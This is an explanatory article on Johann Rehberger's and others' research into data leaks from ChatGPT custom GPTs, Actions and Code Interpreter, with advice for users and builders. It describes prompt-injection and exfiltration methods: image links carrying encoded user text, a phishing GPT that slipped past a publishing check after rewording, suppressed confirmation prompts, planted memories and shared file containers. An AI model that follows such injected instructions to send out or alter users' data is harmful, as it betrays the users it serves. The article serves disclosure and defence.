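# Johann Rehberger's findings on custom GPTs, GPT Actions and Code Interpreter

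## What a custom GPT is and how data can leave it

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, that someone has configured with instructions, files and tools, and may share with others. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. Users often don't know the builder, the person who configured the GPT, and they send it messages and files much as they would in ordinary ChatGPT.

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red and spoke about attacks on chatbots at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2023. In 2023 and 2024 he showed that a custom GPT could send a user's messages to its builder, that outside text could take control of a chat holding uploaded files, and that all the GPTs a person used shared one file store. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. Their replacement, plugins, can still combine one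 person's instructions with another person's data.

### The parts of a custom GPT

Building a custom GPT takes no programming. The builder writes instructions in plain language for what the GPT should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid, and these apply to every conversation. The builder can also attach knowledge files, documents the GPT can draw on, such as a handbook or a price list. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* gives a limit of 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each. The builder can also turn on built-in tools, including web search, image generation and Code Interpreter.

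Code Interpreter, which OpenAI has also called Advanced Data Analysis, runs Python programs on a user's files. For example, a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks which month had the highest sales. The model writes a short program, the tool runs it inside a container (a closed-off computing environment with its own storage), and the answer or a chart appears in the chat. The user doesn't have to write or read the code. The text in the chat therefore affects what happens to the files, even if someone other than the user wrote it.

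A GPT can also reach services outside ChatGPT through Actions or apps, but it can't have both. An Action is a connection, defined by the builder, to an outside web service such as a booking system. An app works through an account the user has connected, such as Slack. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that relevant parts of a user's input may go to the outside service, and that OpenAI neither audits nor controls what the service does with them. ChatGPT may ask for approval first, depending on how the builder set up the GPT and on the type of Action.

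OpenAI assures users on the same help page that builders cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs. That assurance concerns ChatGPT's own screens and records, but a builder who also runs the web service behind an Action receives whatever the GPT sends to that service.

### Sharing and the GPT Store

In November 2023, OpenAI let Plus and Enterprise subscribers build GPTs, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. New GPTs were private by default. In *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, published on Embrace The Red that December, Rehberger described three sharing settings: only the builder, anyone with a link, or public. Choosing public displayed a note that the GPT might appear in the GPT Store, a catalogue OpenAI opened in January 2024.

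When the GPT Store opened, OpenAI said that more than 3 million GPTs had been created. A few weeks later, Originality.ai estimated that about 159,000 were active in the store. Both figures come from Januschewsky's German-language guide *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (2026). If the estimate is roughly right, most GPTs were never listed in the public store.

OpenAI later added settings for organisations that let a builder share a GPT with named colleagues or a whole workspace, which is an organisation's shared area in ChatGPT. Colleagues can be given permission to view the GPT's configuration, but OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* rules out that permission for public links and the store. Members of the public can see a GPT's name, description, example prompts, listed capabilities and perhaps some details about the builder, but they have no setting that shows them its instructions.

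### Retirement and replacement

OpenAI announced the planned retirement on 11 September 2026 in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The dates depend on the account type.

| Date | What happens | Which accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | Creation of new GPTs ends | Affected Enterprise workspaces, except FedRAMP ones |
| 11 December 2026 | GPTs stop working | All plans, unless OpenAI has given the workspace a different date |
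| 28 February 2027 | GPTs stop working | FedRAMP workspaces, and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral |

FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services. People with personal accounts (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) can no longer create or publish GPTs. They can still use existing GPTs until OpenAI retires them, and can edit them with an eligible subscription. In Business and Edu workspaces, whether people can create GPTs depends on the workspace's settings and permissions. OpenAI has told Edu customers to follow the notices for their own workspaces.

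OpenAI has moved the deadline for exempted workspaces from 11 February 2027, the date it set in September, to 28 February. Its *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives the new date, but some of its other help pages still gave the old one after that page changed. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams, also gives 28 February; its author checked OpenAI's pages on 4 December 2026.

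According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT created in an affected Enterprise workspace follows the Enterprise timetable even when someone opens it from a personal account.

A plugin can combine skills (written instructions for particular tasks) with reference files and connected apps. When a builder migrates a GPT, ChatGPT turns its instructions into a skill, copies its knowledge files and keeps any connected apps. Custom Actions are not transferred, so the builder has to rebuild them, as Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, and Januschewsky explain. The new plugin is private at first, so people who used the old GPT do not automatically get access to it.

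Migration thus keeps the builder's instructions and files but removes, at least at first, the connections the builder defined. Some public plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI awards after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy and security review.

### Prompt injection

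Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the chat (direct injection) or put it in a file, web page or other content that the model reads (indirect injection), where the user may never see it.

Rehberger gave a harmless demonstration of the indirect form in 2023 by altering the captions of one of his own videos. When ChatGPT read the transcript, it introduced itself as a funny hacker called Genie and told a joke, although Rehberger had said nothing of the kind in the video. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, published an account by a writer who had tried the demonstration and confirmed it. Hidden instructions in web pages and PDF documents worked too, and could set off other tools that the user had not asked for, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites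 and More*. (The plugins of 2023 were an earlier product with the same name as today's.)

The weakness arises because the software around a language model joins the builder's instructions, the user's messages and the contents of any file or page into one text, which the model then continues. Labels can mark where each piece came from, and training can make a model give some pieces more weight. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and a suitably worded passage in a document may still override it. Language models lack the separate channels for commands and data that database software uses to prevent a customer's name from running as a command.

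In *37C3 New Important Instructions*, his slides for the Hamburg congress, Rehberger listed partial defences: filtering content, having a second model check the first, limiting the length of requests, and giving the model no more privileges than it needs. He wrote that there was "no discrete deterministic solution", meaning no fix guaranteed to work every time, and that there might never be one. This is a practitioner's judgement, for which he offered no proof, but it explains why so much of the practical work concerns what a model can do after an injection has succeeded.

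A malicious builder has an easier task than an outside attacker because the builder writes the GPT's instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message.

### The image-link leak

Exfiltration means sending data to an outside party without the user's consent. In the image-link leak, the user's own app does the sending.

Suppose Ana pastes a note into ChatGPT, "Party for Leo, Saturday at six", and asks for a friendlier wording. Someone else has placed an instruction elsewhere in the text the model is working from, to add an image whose address includes what the user wrote. The model rewrites the note and puts an image link beneath it in Markdown, the notation ChatGPT uses to format its replies, in which a line of text can stand for a picture and give its address. The first part of this address names the other person's server, and the end contains the text of Ana's note.

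Ana's app loads the link like any other picture, by requesting the full address from the server. The server logs the address, as web servers routinely do, and whoever runs the server can read the note in the log. If the server sends back a transparent image one pixel wide, Ana sees only her reworded invitation, and she hasn't had to click on anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that an attacker can also have the model encode the text first, so that the address looks like random characters even to someone who inspects it.

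SecurityWeek reported that Rehberger and another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, found this leak independently in the spring of 2023. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), he disclosed it to OpenAI on 9 April. Willison (2023) described Samoilenko's version on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. When a visitor copied text from an ordinary-looking website, a script added instructions to it, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT. This attack falls between direct and indirect prompt injection, because the victim personally enters instructions that the attacker wrote. Later in 2023, Rehberger built the image route into a custom GPT that posed as a game of tic-tac-toe.

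The leak requires both a model that writes the link and an app that loads it. Nobody can guarantee the model's behaviour, but the app is conventional software, so its makers can restrict it. Rehberger's slides recommend a content security policy, which is a website's list of the servers from which the browser may load material. In December 2023 OpenAI chose instead to test each address with a check known as url_safe.

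Even if images are blocked, data can leave through ordinary links, which can carry it in their addresses in the same way, though the user has to click them. An injected instruction could make Amazon Q, Amazon's business assistant, produce a link containing the earlier chat history. Amazon fixed this by stopping the assistant from producing links at all, as Willison noted in January 2024.

### Three questions for an assessor

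Someone deciding whether to trust an assistant with data can start with what an attacker needs, and ask who wrote the assistant's instructions, what it can read, and how data can leave it.

The builder of a custom GPT writes its instructions, which the public cannot inspect. The model may also follow text in any web page or document that enters the chat. Organisations have some control, since administrators can allow GPTs from outside the organisation, allow only approved ones, or block them all, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

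The data a custom GPT can read includes the user's messages and uploaded files, the GPT's knowledge files, and whatever a connected app makes available. GPTs do not use ChatGPT's saved memory or previous conversations. On the web version, however, a user can bring a GPT into an ongoing conversation by typing its name after an @ sign. OpenAI says the conversation then keeps its current context, so a GPT made by a stranger may use what the user wrote before bringing it in.

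Data can leave a custom GPT through images, links and Actions, among other routes. A workspace owner can restrict Actions to a list of approved domains, or block them by leaving the list empty, but OpenAI applies this restriction only to GPTs created in that workspace. An organisation that allows outside GPTs therefore cannot rely on its list to control where their Actions send data. Personal accounts have no workspace owner to set these limits, so their users depend on the approval prompts and their own judgement of the GPT's builder.

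## Checking a GPT built by a stranger: hidden images and Actions

When OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023, it promised that builders would not receive users' chats and that users would choose whether a GPT could send data to an outside service (*Introducing GPTs*, 2023). Within a week, Rehberger had built a GPT that sent a user's messages to its builder without offering the user that choice.

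### The tic-tac-toe GPT

Rehberger's GPT, The Thief, offered a game of tic-tac-toe. SecurityWeek reported that before the first move, the GPT asked for the player's email address and a password, supposedly to personalise the game and complete a security process. The GPT then sent the answers to Rehberger's server through a hidden image. He published the demonstration on Embrace The Red on 12 December 2023, after OpenAI closed his report of it.

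Asking for a password under a pretext is ordinary phishing, and a wary player would refuse. But the GPT passed on everything the player told it, so it would still have leaked that player's other messages.

The Thief used the image-link leak, not an Action. People often confuse the two because either can send a user's words to a builder's server. The hidden image had no written specification naming the server, as an Action does, and it didn't trigger the approval request that ChatGPT may show before running an Action.

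The demonstration shows that a stranger could build such a GPT with little more than written instructions and a server to receive the data. It had no real victims, so it doesn't show how many players would have typed in a password or how many other builders had done the same thing.

### The publishing check

OpenAI had also announced new systems to stop people from sharing harmful GPTs, including fraudulent ones. When Rehberger first tried to share The Thief, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", ChatGPT refused and cited OpenAI's brand and usage guidelines. After he changed the wording slightly, ChatGPT accepted it, and anyone could use the GPT. Rehberger suspected that a language model was judging the instructions, in which case a dubious GPT might sometimes pass by chance. He then limited access to people with the link, which kept the GPT out of the store.

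This tested the check as it stood in November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, the company added a review by both people and software for the store, which opened in January 2024, and required builders to verify a name or website. That same month, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024) described malicious GPTs that the team had built at Ben-Gurion University, including coding assistants that suggested harmful code. Some of the attacks failed or got the GPT removed, but the team got past many of the defences.

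The team also asked ChatGPT to find attacks in transcripts of conversations with these GPTs, and it recognised all of them except data theft. When the researchers gave it the GPTs' instructions, files and Actions instead, it recognised every attack. They had written only a handful of GPTs, so the result is suggestive at best. But data theft is plausibly easier to find in the configuration, which OpenAI can inspect and the public cannot.

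It is unknown how many GPTs in the store worked like The Thief. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports a check of 1,000 GPTs from the store, which found gambling and other services that broke OpenAI's rules, but no malicious redirects to other websites. The check did not measure data theft.

If a GPT fails the automatic check, OpenAI still lets its builder edit it and try again. That is fair to someone who made an honest mistake, but it also lets a dishonest builder look for wording that passes.

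### How an Action sends data

For each Action, the builder writes a specification that lists the server to call, its operations, and the parameters (pieces of information) each operation takes. ChatGPT adds this specification to the text the model works from. When a user's message seems to call for one of the operations, the model fills in the parameters from the conversation, and OpenAI's servers send the request. The model then uses the service's response in its reply.

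The data that leaves the chat therefore depends heavily on how broadly the builder has defined the parameters. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) describes Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes and had two Actions. One sent the user's ingredients and dietary preferences to a recipe service, while the other sent the user's whole query, including any health information, to an advertising service.

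Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* that ChatGPT showed users only the domain name during an Action call. In their example, the screen read "Talking to github.com" while the Action visited an attacker's page on that site. GitHub hosts pages for millions of people, so the domain name did not tell the user whose page it was.

OpenAI's own servers make the request, so a flaw in Actions can also endanger OpenAI. In 2025, the security engineer Jacob Krut obtained an access token for OpenAI's cloud systems because Actions poorly checked the addresses builders entered. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

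### Whom the confirmation flag protects

The `x-openai-isConsequential` flag, which the builder can set for each operation, partly determines whether ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation before making a call. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes its effects.

| Flag | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| True | Asks for confirmation every time, with no "always allow" button |
| False | Shows an "always allow" button |
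| Absent | Treats GET requests as false and all others as true |

A GET request normally reads information, while other requests, such as POST, normally submit or change it. OpenAI gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential operation.

Rehberger discussed the flag in May 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*. He had shown that instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT create an image or delete the user's saved memories. He wrote that Actions could be vulnerable too, and recommended the flag to builders because it put the user in control. He also thought the confirmation screen should show more clearly what the Action was about to do.

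His advice works well when the builder is honest. Suppose an honest builder's GPT reads web pages and can send email through an Action, and one page contains a hidden instruction to email the conversation to a stranger. If the flag is true, ChatGPT has to ask the user before sending the email, and a user who never wanted one sent has a good reason to refuse. This situation is realistic, since 92.3% of the GPTs that Wu and colleagues collected could browse the web.

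A dishonest builder can set the flag to false, and once a user has pressed "always allow", later calls go through without confirmation. Leaving the flag out and using a GET request has the same effect, and a GET request can carry a user's words in its URL, just as an image link can. The default depends on the type of request, which doesn't reliably indicate whether the request sends out private data.

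Builders know they control this. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several complained that repeated confirmations made their GPTs awkward to use, especially by voice. One found that setting the flag to false solved the problem, and another confirmed that this worked even for a POST request. Their reasons were ordinary, but someone who wants to avoid attention can use the same setting.

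OpenAI's documentation supports this reading. The flag is part of the specification, which the builder writes, and the production notes describe no way for a user to override it. The notes also advise builders not to encourage the use of an Action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service, but a dishonest builder can ignore this advice. In 2023 OpenAI promised that users would choose whether data went to an outside service. It now tells builders only that users "may be asked" to approve an Action.

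Even a mandatory confirmation helps only if the user reads it. Psychology, one of the GPTs that Antebi and colleagues built, invited people to talk about their problems and sent their messages to an outside server through an Action. ChatGPT did ask for permission, but the researchers expected that people who trusted OpenAI would rarely open the request to see what data it contained. They did not test this on users.

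### What GPTs with Actions collect

Two studies examined what data builders request through Actions. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, 2026) combined listings they gathered in April 2024 with an existing dataset, for a total of 343,122 GPTs. Only 8,192 had an Action, and the researchers could reliably extract the parameters of 5,286 of those. They labelled 775 parameters by hand to train a classifier, which then sorted all 44,102 parameters.

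About 35% of the parameters were for personal or sensitive data. Roughly a third of these were for web addresses and language settings, which are often harmless. But 5,083 parameters, or 11.5% of the total, could contain a user's whole message or conversation, and 779 were for passwords.

The researchers then compared the parameters with the privacy policies that builders had linked to. For 15% of the GPTs, the policy disclosed everything the Actions collected. For 43%, it disclosed only part, and for 38% the policy was missing, unusable or silent about the data in question. The researchers left out the rest because their policies were not in English. The 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs in that group had no parameters for personal data. Only 39 collected personal data and fully disclosed it.

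The team rebuilt three Actions and pointed them at its own servers to see what ChatGPT sent. A weather Action received only the place the user had typed, with no location data added. An Action with a field for the user's original text received the full message, including personal details, even though the field's description included an instruction to mask them. In the third Action, for writing CVs, the model filled in as many fields as it could from what the user had written. Some builders evidently believed that asking the model to remove names would filter them out, but it did not in this test.

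Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 119,543 GPTs collected in May 2024. They found that 4.6% had Actions, and 82.9% of those Actions connected to a service run by someone other than the GPT's builder. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of these were API keys, the codes that identify an account to a service. Passwords were requested by 0.7% of GPTs with Actions. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

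An Action can have a legitimate reason to include a parameter for personal data, since a service that writes CVs needs a name and an email address. The studies do not cover what happens to the data after the service receives it. Both relied largely on public directories, so they probably missed many GPTs that people shared only by link. An analysis of Actions also cannot find a GPT like The Thief, which sent data out without using one.

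### Checks before using a stranger's GPT

A user can begin with the builder's profile, which may show a name supported by billing details or a website the builder has proved they own. This makes the builder easier to trace but doesn't show what the GPT does with data. In early 2024, a builder could remain anonymous by sharing a GPT only through a link, and Antebi and colleagues warned that users could mistake such a GPT for one from the store.

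If a GPT has Actions, OpenAI requires the builder to link to a privacy policy before sharing the GPT publicly. The policy should name the service and list the kinds of data the GPT asks for. Many don't. Carrillo and colleagues found hundreds of policy links that went to Google's website and 142 that went to a Canadian government site. A missing or irrelevant policy is a good reason not to use the GPT, and even a proper policy only helps if the builder follows it.

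When ChatGPT asks for approval, the user should open the request, read the data it contains, and avoid "always allow". These steps don't prevent leaks through images. If a GPT asks for a password in the chat, the user has good reason to leave, because an Action that needs access to an account can use the service's own sign-in page instead.

Someone with technical skill can test the GPT with made-up details and watch the browser's network traffic for images from unfamiliar servers. Requests made by Actions won't appear there, or in an employer's network logs, because OpenAI's servers send them. A GPT that seems safe in a short test may also behave differently later.

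A workspace owner deciding whether to approve an outside GPT can ask the builder for a copy of the configuration, but cannot independently confirm that it matches the live GPT. The builder can also change a published GPT at any time. OpenAI makes conversations with GPTs available through its Compliance Platform, which can help an organisation find out what its staff disclosed, but only after the fact.

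An organisation could also rebuild a useful outside GPT in its own workspace, where its list of approved domains would apply to the GPT's Actions. Most Enterprise customers lost that option in October 2026, when GPT creation closed to them.

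## Checking what happens to uploaded files: injected instructions and shared storage

An attacker may want to steal a file uploaded to ChatGPT, or may use the file to carry instructions into the chat. A user needs to know what else can read the file to judge the risk of theft, and who wrote it to judge the risk of hidden instructions.

### How a web page could steal uploaded files

On 10 November 2023 Rehberger reported on X that a web page could make ChatGPT send out files the user had uploaded to Code Interpreter. Instructions on the page told ChatGPT to encode the files as a string of text and pass it to another site. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware then reproduced the attack. Rehberger's post appears in Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new code interpreting tool could become a hacker's paradise*.

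Piltch uploaded a text file containing a made-up password and API key. He also built a web page that contained a weather forecast and instructions for ChatGPT. When he gave ChatGPT the page's address, it collected the contents of his file, converted them into one long URL-encoded line of text, and sent it to a server he controlled, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole*.

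The attack combined abilities that were fairly harmless separately. Code Interpreter's container had no internet connection, so a program running there could read and encode a file but couldn't send it anywhere. But ChatGPT could contact outside servers by opening web pages. The encoding suggests that Piltch's data travelled inside a web address, as data does in the image-link leak.

The attack worked only if the victim had a ChatGPT Plus subscription, which Code Interpreter required at the time, had a file worth stealing in the container, and pasted in the address of the malicious page. TechRadar stressed that an attacker couldn't use the method to take just anyone's data, but added that someone could hijack a legitimate website and put the instructions there. That makes the third condition much easier to meet, because people routinely paste in addresses of pages they trust and ask for a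 summary.

Piltch's success shows that the attack didn't depend on anything peculiar to Rehberger's set-up. An attempt could still fail, because a model may follow an injected instruction in one chat and ignore it in the next. The attack also didn't need a custom GPT, so even a user who carefully checked who had built each GPT could have had a file stolen.

### An uploaded image that changed ChatGPT's memory

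In May 2024, Rehberger used an uploaded file to attack ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI had recently introduced the feature, which was on by default and saves facts about a user, then adds them to the text the model works from in later chats. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger uploaded an image containing a prompt injection and asked ChatGPT to analyse it. ChatGPT then wrote new entries to its memory.

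A Google document that ChatGPT opened through a connected account had the same effect. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and recalled these memories in a new conversation.

Web pages were harder to use for injecting instructions. ChatGPT read Rehberger's test page but at first refused to save anything from it. He got round this by having the page ask for a picture and then for a memory to be saved, which worked at least two or three times. Another method, which delayed the instruction until a later message, worked only occasionally. He suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a filter for web pages but not for images and connected documents. If so, ChatGPT had the least protection against the material that users probably trusted most because they had chosen it themselves, even though an image or document may have come from anyone.

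Rehberger could add dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. The main sign of a change was a "Memory updated" notice above ChatGPT's reply, which users could click to see what had changed. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue", a category separate from security vulnerabilities. Rehberger disagreed with this classification because a stranger's text could alter data stored in a user's account and influence every later chat.

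*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes planting a memory containing instructions for ChatGPT to keep sending out the user's conversations. The attack worked in versions of the app that still loaded images from an attacker's server. The instructions could arrive in a website, a document or an image, so a single malicious file could expose what the user typed long after closing the chat where they uploaded it.

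### One container for every GPT

The Embrace The Red post that names Advanced Data Analysis, *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs* (early 2024), describes a different flaw, which required no malicious web page or file. It reported that each user had a single container, where ordinary ChatGPT and every GPT with Code Interpreter enabled ran code and stored files.

Rehberger tested for shared storage by uploading a test file in ordinary ChatGPT and then opening a stranger's public GPT. Both chats showed the same name for the computer they were running on, and the GPT could list and overwrite the test file.

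Suppose Ben uploads a spreadsheet of his household finances to ordinary ChatGPT and asks for a chart of his spending. ChatGPT saves the spreadsheet in the container. Soon afterwards, he opens a stranger's holiday-planning GPT. He doesn't give it the spreadsheet or mention money, but the GPT has Code Interpreter enabled, and its builder has instructed the model to look for files in the container. The model runs a short program that opens the spreadsheet and adds Ben's salary and rent to the text the model is working from.

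The builder still needs a way to get the figures out, such as an Action or an image link, but can tamper with them without one. The GPT could change some of the numbers and save the spreadsheet under its old name. If Ben then went back to ordinary ChatGPT and asked for his yearly total, ChatGPT would calculate it from the altered file, and he would have little reason to doubt the answer.

The flaw also exposed knowledge files, even those of private GPTs. When a GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied that GPT's knowledge files into the user's container, where the user's other GPTs could read them. For example, an employee might ask a company's private GPT to calculate a quotation from a confidential price list. Once the code had run, the next public GPT the employee opened could read the price list.

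*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* independently confirmed the sharing and described the reverse attack, in which a user steals builders' files. The researchers opened several GPTs one after another and found that the last one had access to the files of all the others. A thief could therefore build a GPT with no safeguards, open it after the GPTs whose files they wanted, and use it to read those files, however carefully the other builders had written their instructions.

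Users had no dependable way to clear the container. ChatGPT discarded it and its files after a period of inactivity, but Rehberger couldn't determine how long. A command that had once seemed to force a reset no longer worked, and ChatGPT had no reset button. Users could ask Code Interpreter to delete particular files, but only those who knew about the problem would think to do so.

Rehberger and *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* both found that different users' containers were separate. A malicious GPT could therefore reach only the files of the person who had opened it, and only those in the container at the time. It could not read every customer's files in one attack. A popular GPT could still have gone through its users' files one person at a time, though neither investigation found a GPT that did.

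### Why the overlap had seemed harmless

People knew about the overlapping storage before custom GPTs existed. In May 2023 someone exploring Code Interpreter saved a file in one conversation and found it again in another, despite a reply from ChatGPT that no data was kept between conversations. A model has no special access to information about the computer it runs on, so an assessor shouldn't rely on its replies as evidence of isolation.

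In an online discussion that year, a commenter writing as one of the people behind the feature said OpenAI gave each user only one sandbox, so files from simultaneous sessions could overlap. The commenter conceded that this was slightly surprising but said it had "no security impact". The remark was informal, and OpenAI did not publish it as a security assessment.

The reasoning made sense for the product at the time. The developers treated the container much like a computer rented from a cloud company, where the customer may look at anything on the machine and other customers can't get in. If all the chats using a container belong to one user, a chat that reads another chat's files only gives that user access to their own files. The argument had a weakness even then, because a prompt injection in one chat could have reached files left over from another.

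After OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, Ben's container could run code that followed the instructions of a builder he had never met, alongside code that followed his own. Other customers still couldn't get into his container themselves, but Ben could now let a builder's instructions in by opening their GPT. The sharing hadn't changed since May, but the addition of custom GPTs turned an odd design into a security flaw.

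Rehberger advised OpenAI to give every GPT session its own container and to scan GPTs for hidden or malicious instructions. OpenAI fixed the isolation flaw in May 2024.

### Advice for users

Rehberger told users not to upload or create sensitive files in Code Interpreter if they couldn't accept a leak. That advice still applies because the fix separated GPTs from one another but didn't address hostile text inside a chat. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* later described another way uploaded files could leak from the container.

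He also suggested listing the files in the container and deleting them when a task was finished. This matters less now. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, found that a conversation starts a container when it needs one, and that the container resets when the session ends. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, got a similar description from ChatGPT, which is weaker evidence, for the reason given above.

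A session can last for several hours, however, and the files in it are still exposed to one another. Park wrote a program that keeps running in the container, watches for new documents, and replaces their links with links to phishing sites. A single injected instruction could start such a program and put every document the user uploaded later in the session at risk. The user might then download an altered report and send it to colleagues, who would have no reason to suspect it.

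It therefore makes sense to start a new chat for a sensitive file and to keep web pages, documents from strangers and other people's GPTs out of that chat. OpenAI will retire GPTs, but Rehberger's warning to be careful with third-party ones also applies to any plugin whose instructions someone else wrote.

The web-page attack of 2023 would probably be harder to repeat now. When Willison asked ChatGPT to build a web address containing extra text and download a file from it, the download tool refused because the address hadn't already appeared in the conversation. The browsing tool accepted a short address built this way but blocked a longer one containing his earlier messages. Willison thought these restrictions were safe but wondered whether an experienced attacker could get around them. Pasting an unfamiliar address into a chat that holds a confidential file is still an unnecessary risk.

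Deleting a file from the container may also leave a copy elsewhere in the account, so a user who is clearing up should check the amount of storage in use, which ChatGPT displays under Settings. OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* lists an allowance of 25 gigabytes per user, shared across chats, projects and GPT knowledge files. Sharing an allowance doesn't mean that GPTs can read each other's files. For memory, Rehberger advised opening every "Memory updated" notice, reviewing the saved entries regularly, and turning the feature off if it isn't needed.

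### Advice for builders

Rehberger advised builders to disable Code Interpreter in any private GPT with knowledge files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) had already recommended this and urged builders not to upload confidential files at all. Rehberger noticed that OpenAI had started leaving the tool off by default in new GPTs.

The advice still applies even though the flaw that prompted it is gone, because a GPT's own users can often download its knowledge files without involving a second GPT. OpenAI has warned builders of this since November 2023, when it added a notice to the upload screen, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported.

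In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference the setting makes. They tested 450 GPTs, chosen at random from those with knowledge files on a list from July 2024, after OpenAI had fixed the isolation flaw.

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that let a user download knowledge files |
|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) |
| Off | 154 | 0 |

OpenAI had a safeguard that stopped ordinary users from downloading the original files, but it didn't cover copies, which Code Interpreter could make on request. The researchers examined 566 of the PDFs they obtained and found that 163 explicitly forbade reproduction, including internal documents from a listed company.

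Telling the GPT to keep its files secret helped only sometimes. Six of the 12 GPTs that resisted did so because of such instructions. The researchers then tried three protective instructions, each alone and with each of three ordinary sets of GPT instructions. The one that expressly forbade downloads blocked them all in three of its four set-ups, while each of the others did so in only one. A builder can't easily predict which wording will work, but the Code Interpreter setting worked in every case tested.

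Turning Code Interpreter off protects the original files but not necessarily their contents. When a GPT searched its knowledge files, ChatGPT's server sent text from them to the user's browser, including passages that never appeared on screen. Shen and colleagues recovered the full text of 55.3% of the knowledge files in the GPTs they tested this way, without Code Interpreter. Turning it off will also inconvenience some builders, since OpenAI's *Knowledge in GPTs* says that certain file types work only when it is on.

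A builder asked on OpenAI's developer forum how to let a GPT use proprietary files without exposing them (*Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files*). Someone replied that there was no reasonable way, and that builders should treat everything a custom GPT can access as public. That is the safest rule while GPTs remain in use.

Builders should remove confidential files from a GPT before migrating it to a plugin, because the original GPT becomes read-only afterwards, according to OpenAI's *GPTs ChatGPT Enterprise version*. Otherwise, they may end up with one copy of a file in the plugin and another in a GPT they can no longer edit.

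## Checking whether a fix holds: OpenAI's responses from 2023 to 2026

Rehberger's posts on Embrace The Red record when he reported each flaw to OpenAI, what reply he got, and when a repair followed.

| What Rehberger reported | OpenAI's reply | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023: the image-link leak | "Won't fix" | Partial: the url_safe check, web version only, December 2023 |
| Early November 2023: one container for all of a user's GPTs | Confirmed as a security problem, then no answer to his questions; he published after 90 days | Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs by early 2024; OpenAI addressed the sharing in May 2024 |
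| 13 November 2023: the tic-tac-toe GPT | Closed on 15 November as "Not Applicable"; no answer to two follow-ups | None recorded for the GPT itself; url_safe later restricted its image route |
| May 2024: false memories planted by prompt injection | Closed as a model safety issue | Still possible in September 2024 |
| June 2024: a lasting leak through memory and the macOS app | None recorded | Image route closed in September 2024 |
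| October 2024: ways around url_safe | No update by August 2025 | Further restrictions around August 2025 |

Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* reports OpenAI's "won't fix" decision. OpenAI left the image-link leak open for eight months, then introduced the url_safe check within nine days of Rehberger publishing the tic-tac-toe demonstration. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though OpenAI may already have been working on the check.

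Switching Code Interpreter off by default reduced the number of GPTs that copied knowledge files into the shared container, but a dishonest builder could still switch it on. The May 2024 repair addressed the sharing itself, though Rehberger's one-line note about it doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. Park's later finding that a conversation starts its own container is better evidence that the repair held.

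### Security or model safety?

OpenAI accepted the isolation flaw as a security problem but rejected the report on the tic-tac-toe GPT, although Rehberger submitted the two within days of each other. Other researchers had reports rejected too. Joe B Security's *Navigating the Hidden Risks of Custom GPT Configurations* describes Confide in Claire, a GPT that invited people to share what was troubling them and sent a summary to the researcher's server. Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, marked the report "Not Applicable" because model safety was outside the programme's scope.

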